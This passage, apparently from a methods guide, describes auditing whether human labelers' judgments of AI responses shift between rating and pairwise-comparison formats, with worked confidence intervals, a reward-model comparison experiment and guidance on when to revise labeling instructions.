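| Longer | 55% | 53% | +2 points | −4 to +8 |

For confidence, 32 reversals favor the confident response in the comparison and 8 favor it in the ratings. With $n$ pairs, $b$ reversals in one direction and $c$ in the other, the net shift and its standard error are

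$$\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{32-8}{200}=0.12, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{40-2.88}}{200}\approx 0.030$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of 6 points. This calculation assumes the pairs are independent, although each labeler judged 20 of them. Suppose resampling whole labelers gives a wider interval, from 4 to 20 points. The shift is still clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain. Halving the margin would take about four times as many pairs and labelers.

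It helps to check the reversals against something other than the labelers' judgments. Of the 40 reversals involving confidence, 30 concern facts that a specialist can check without seeing the labelers' answers. The ratings favored the more accurate response in 22 of the 30 (73%, 95% interval about 54% to 88%). This is moderate evidence that a confident tone misled people when they compared responses.

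Four hundred pairs are too few for training, so the team collects ratings and comparisons for 10,000 more. It trains one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, using the same responses and the same starting model for both. The team then uses each reward model to select the best of 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts, and new labelers judge the selected responses in both formats.

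On 300 prompts, the reward models pick different responses and both formats produce a winner. The comparison-trained model's pick wins 57% of the time when people compare responses and 47% when they rate them. If the two formats give different winners on 66 of these prompts, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. The format therefore affects both which response the system selects and how good that response appears. If one reward model had won clearly under both formats, the team would have had a good reason to use it.

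### What the result should change

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Every interval lies within the limit set in advance, and the evaluation format doesn't affect which reward model wins | Nothing |
| Labelers shift on an attribute that the instructions don't address clearly | The instructions, followed by a new audit |
| The shift remains after the instructions change, and outside checks favor one format | The format |

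If an interval includes both zero and the limit, the team should collect more data rather than conclude that nothing is wrong. In this example, the interval for length stays within 10 points of zero, so length needs no action. For confidence, the team should first tell labelers to check facts before considering tone, because changing the instructions is easier than changing the format. If the shift persists in a new sample, the team can use the crossed design to decide whether to change the layout or the form of the answer.

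Some shifts involve qualities that nobody can check, such as warmth. More data won't show how much warmth should count, so the team has to decide and state its decision in the instructions.

Passing the audit doesn't prove that the judgments are right. Alexander and Kling call agreement between formats convergent validity and warn that passing such tests shows only that answers are coherent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect labelers who interpret a word differently but stick to their interpretations. One labeler may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Interviews with a few labelers could reveal these differences. The specialist should also check some pairs on which the formats agree, since labelers may miss the same error in both formats.
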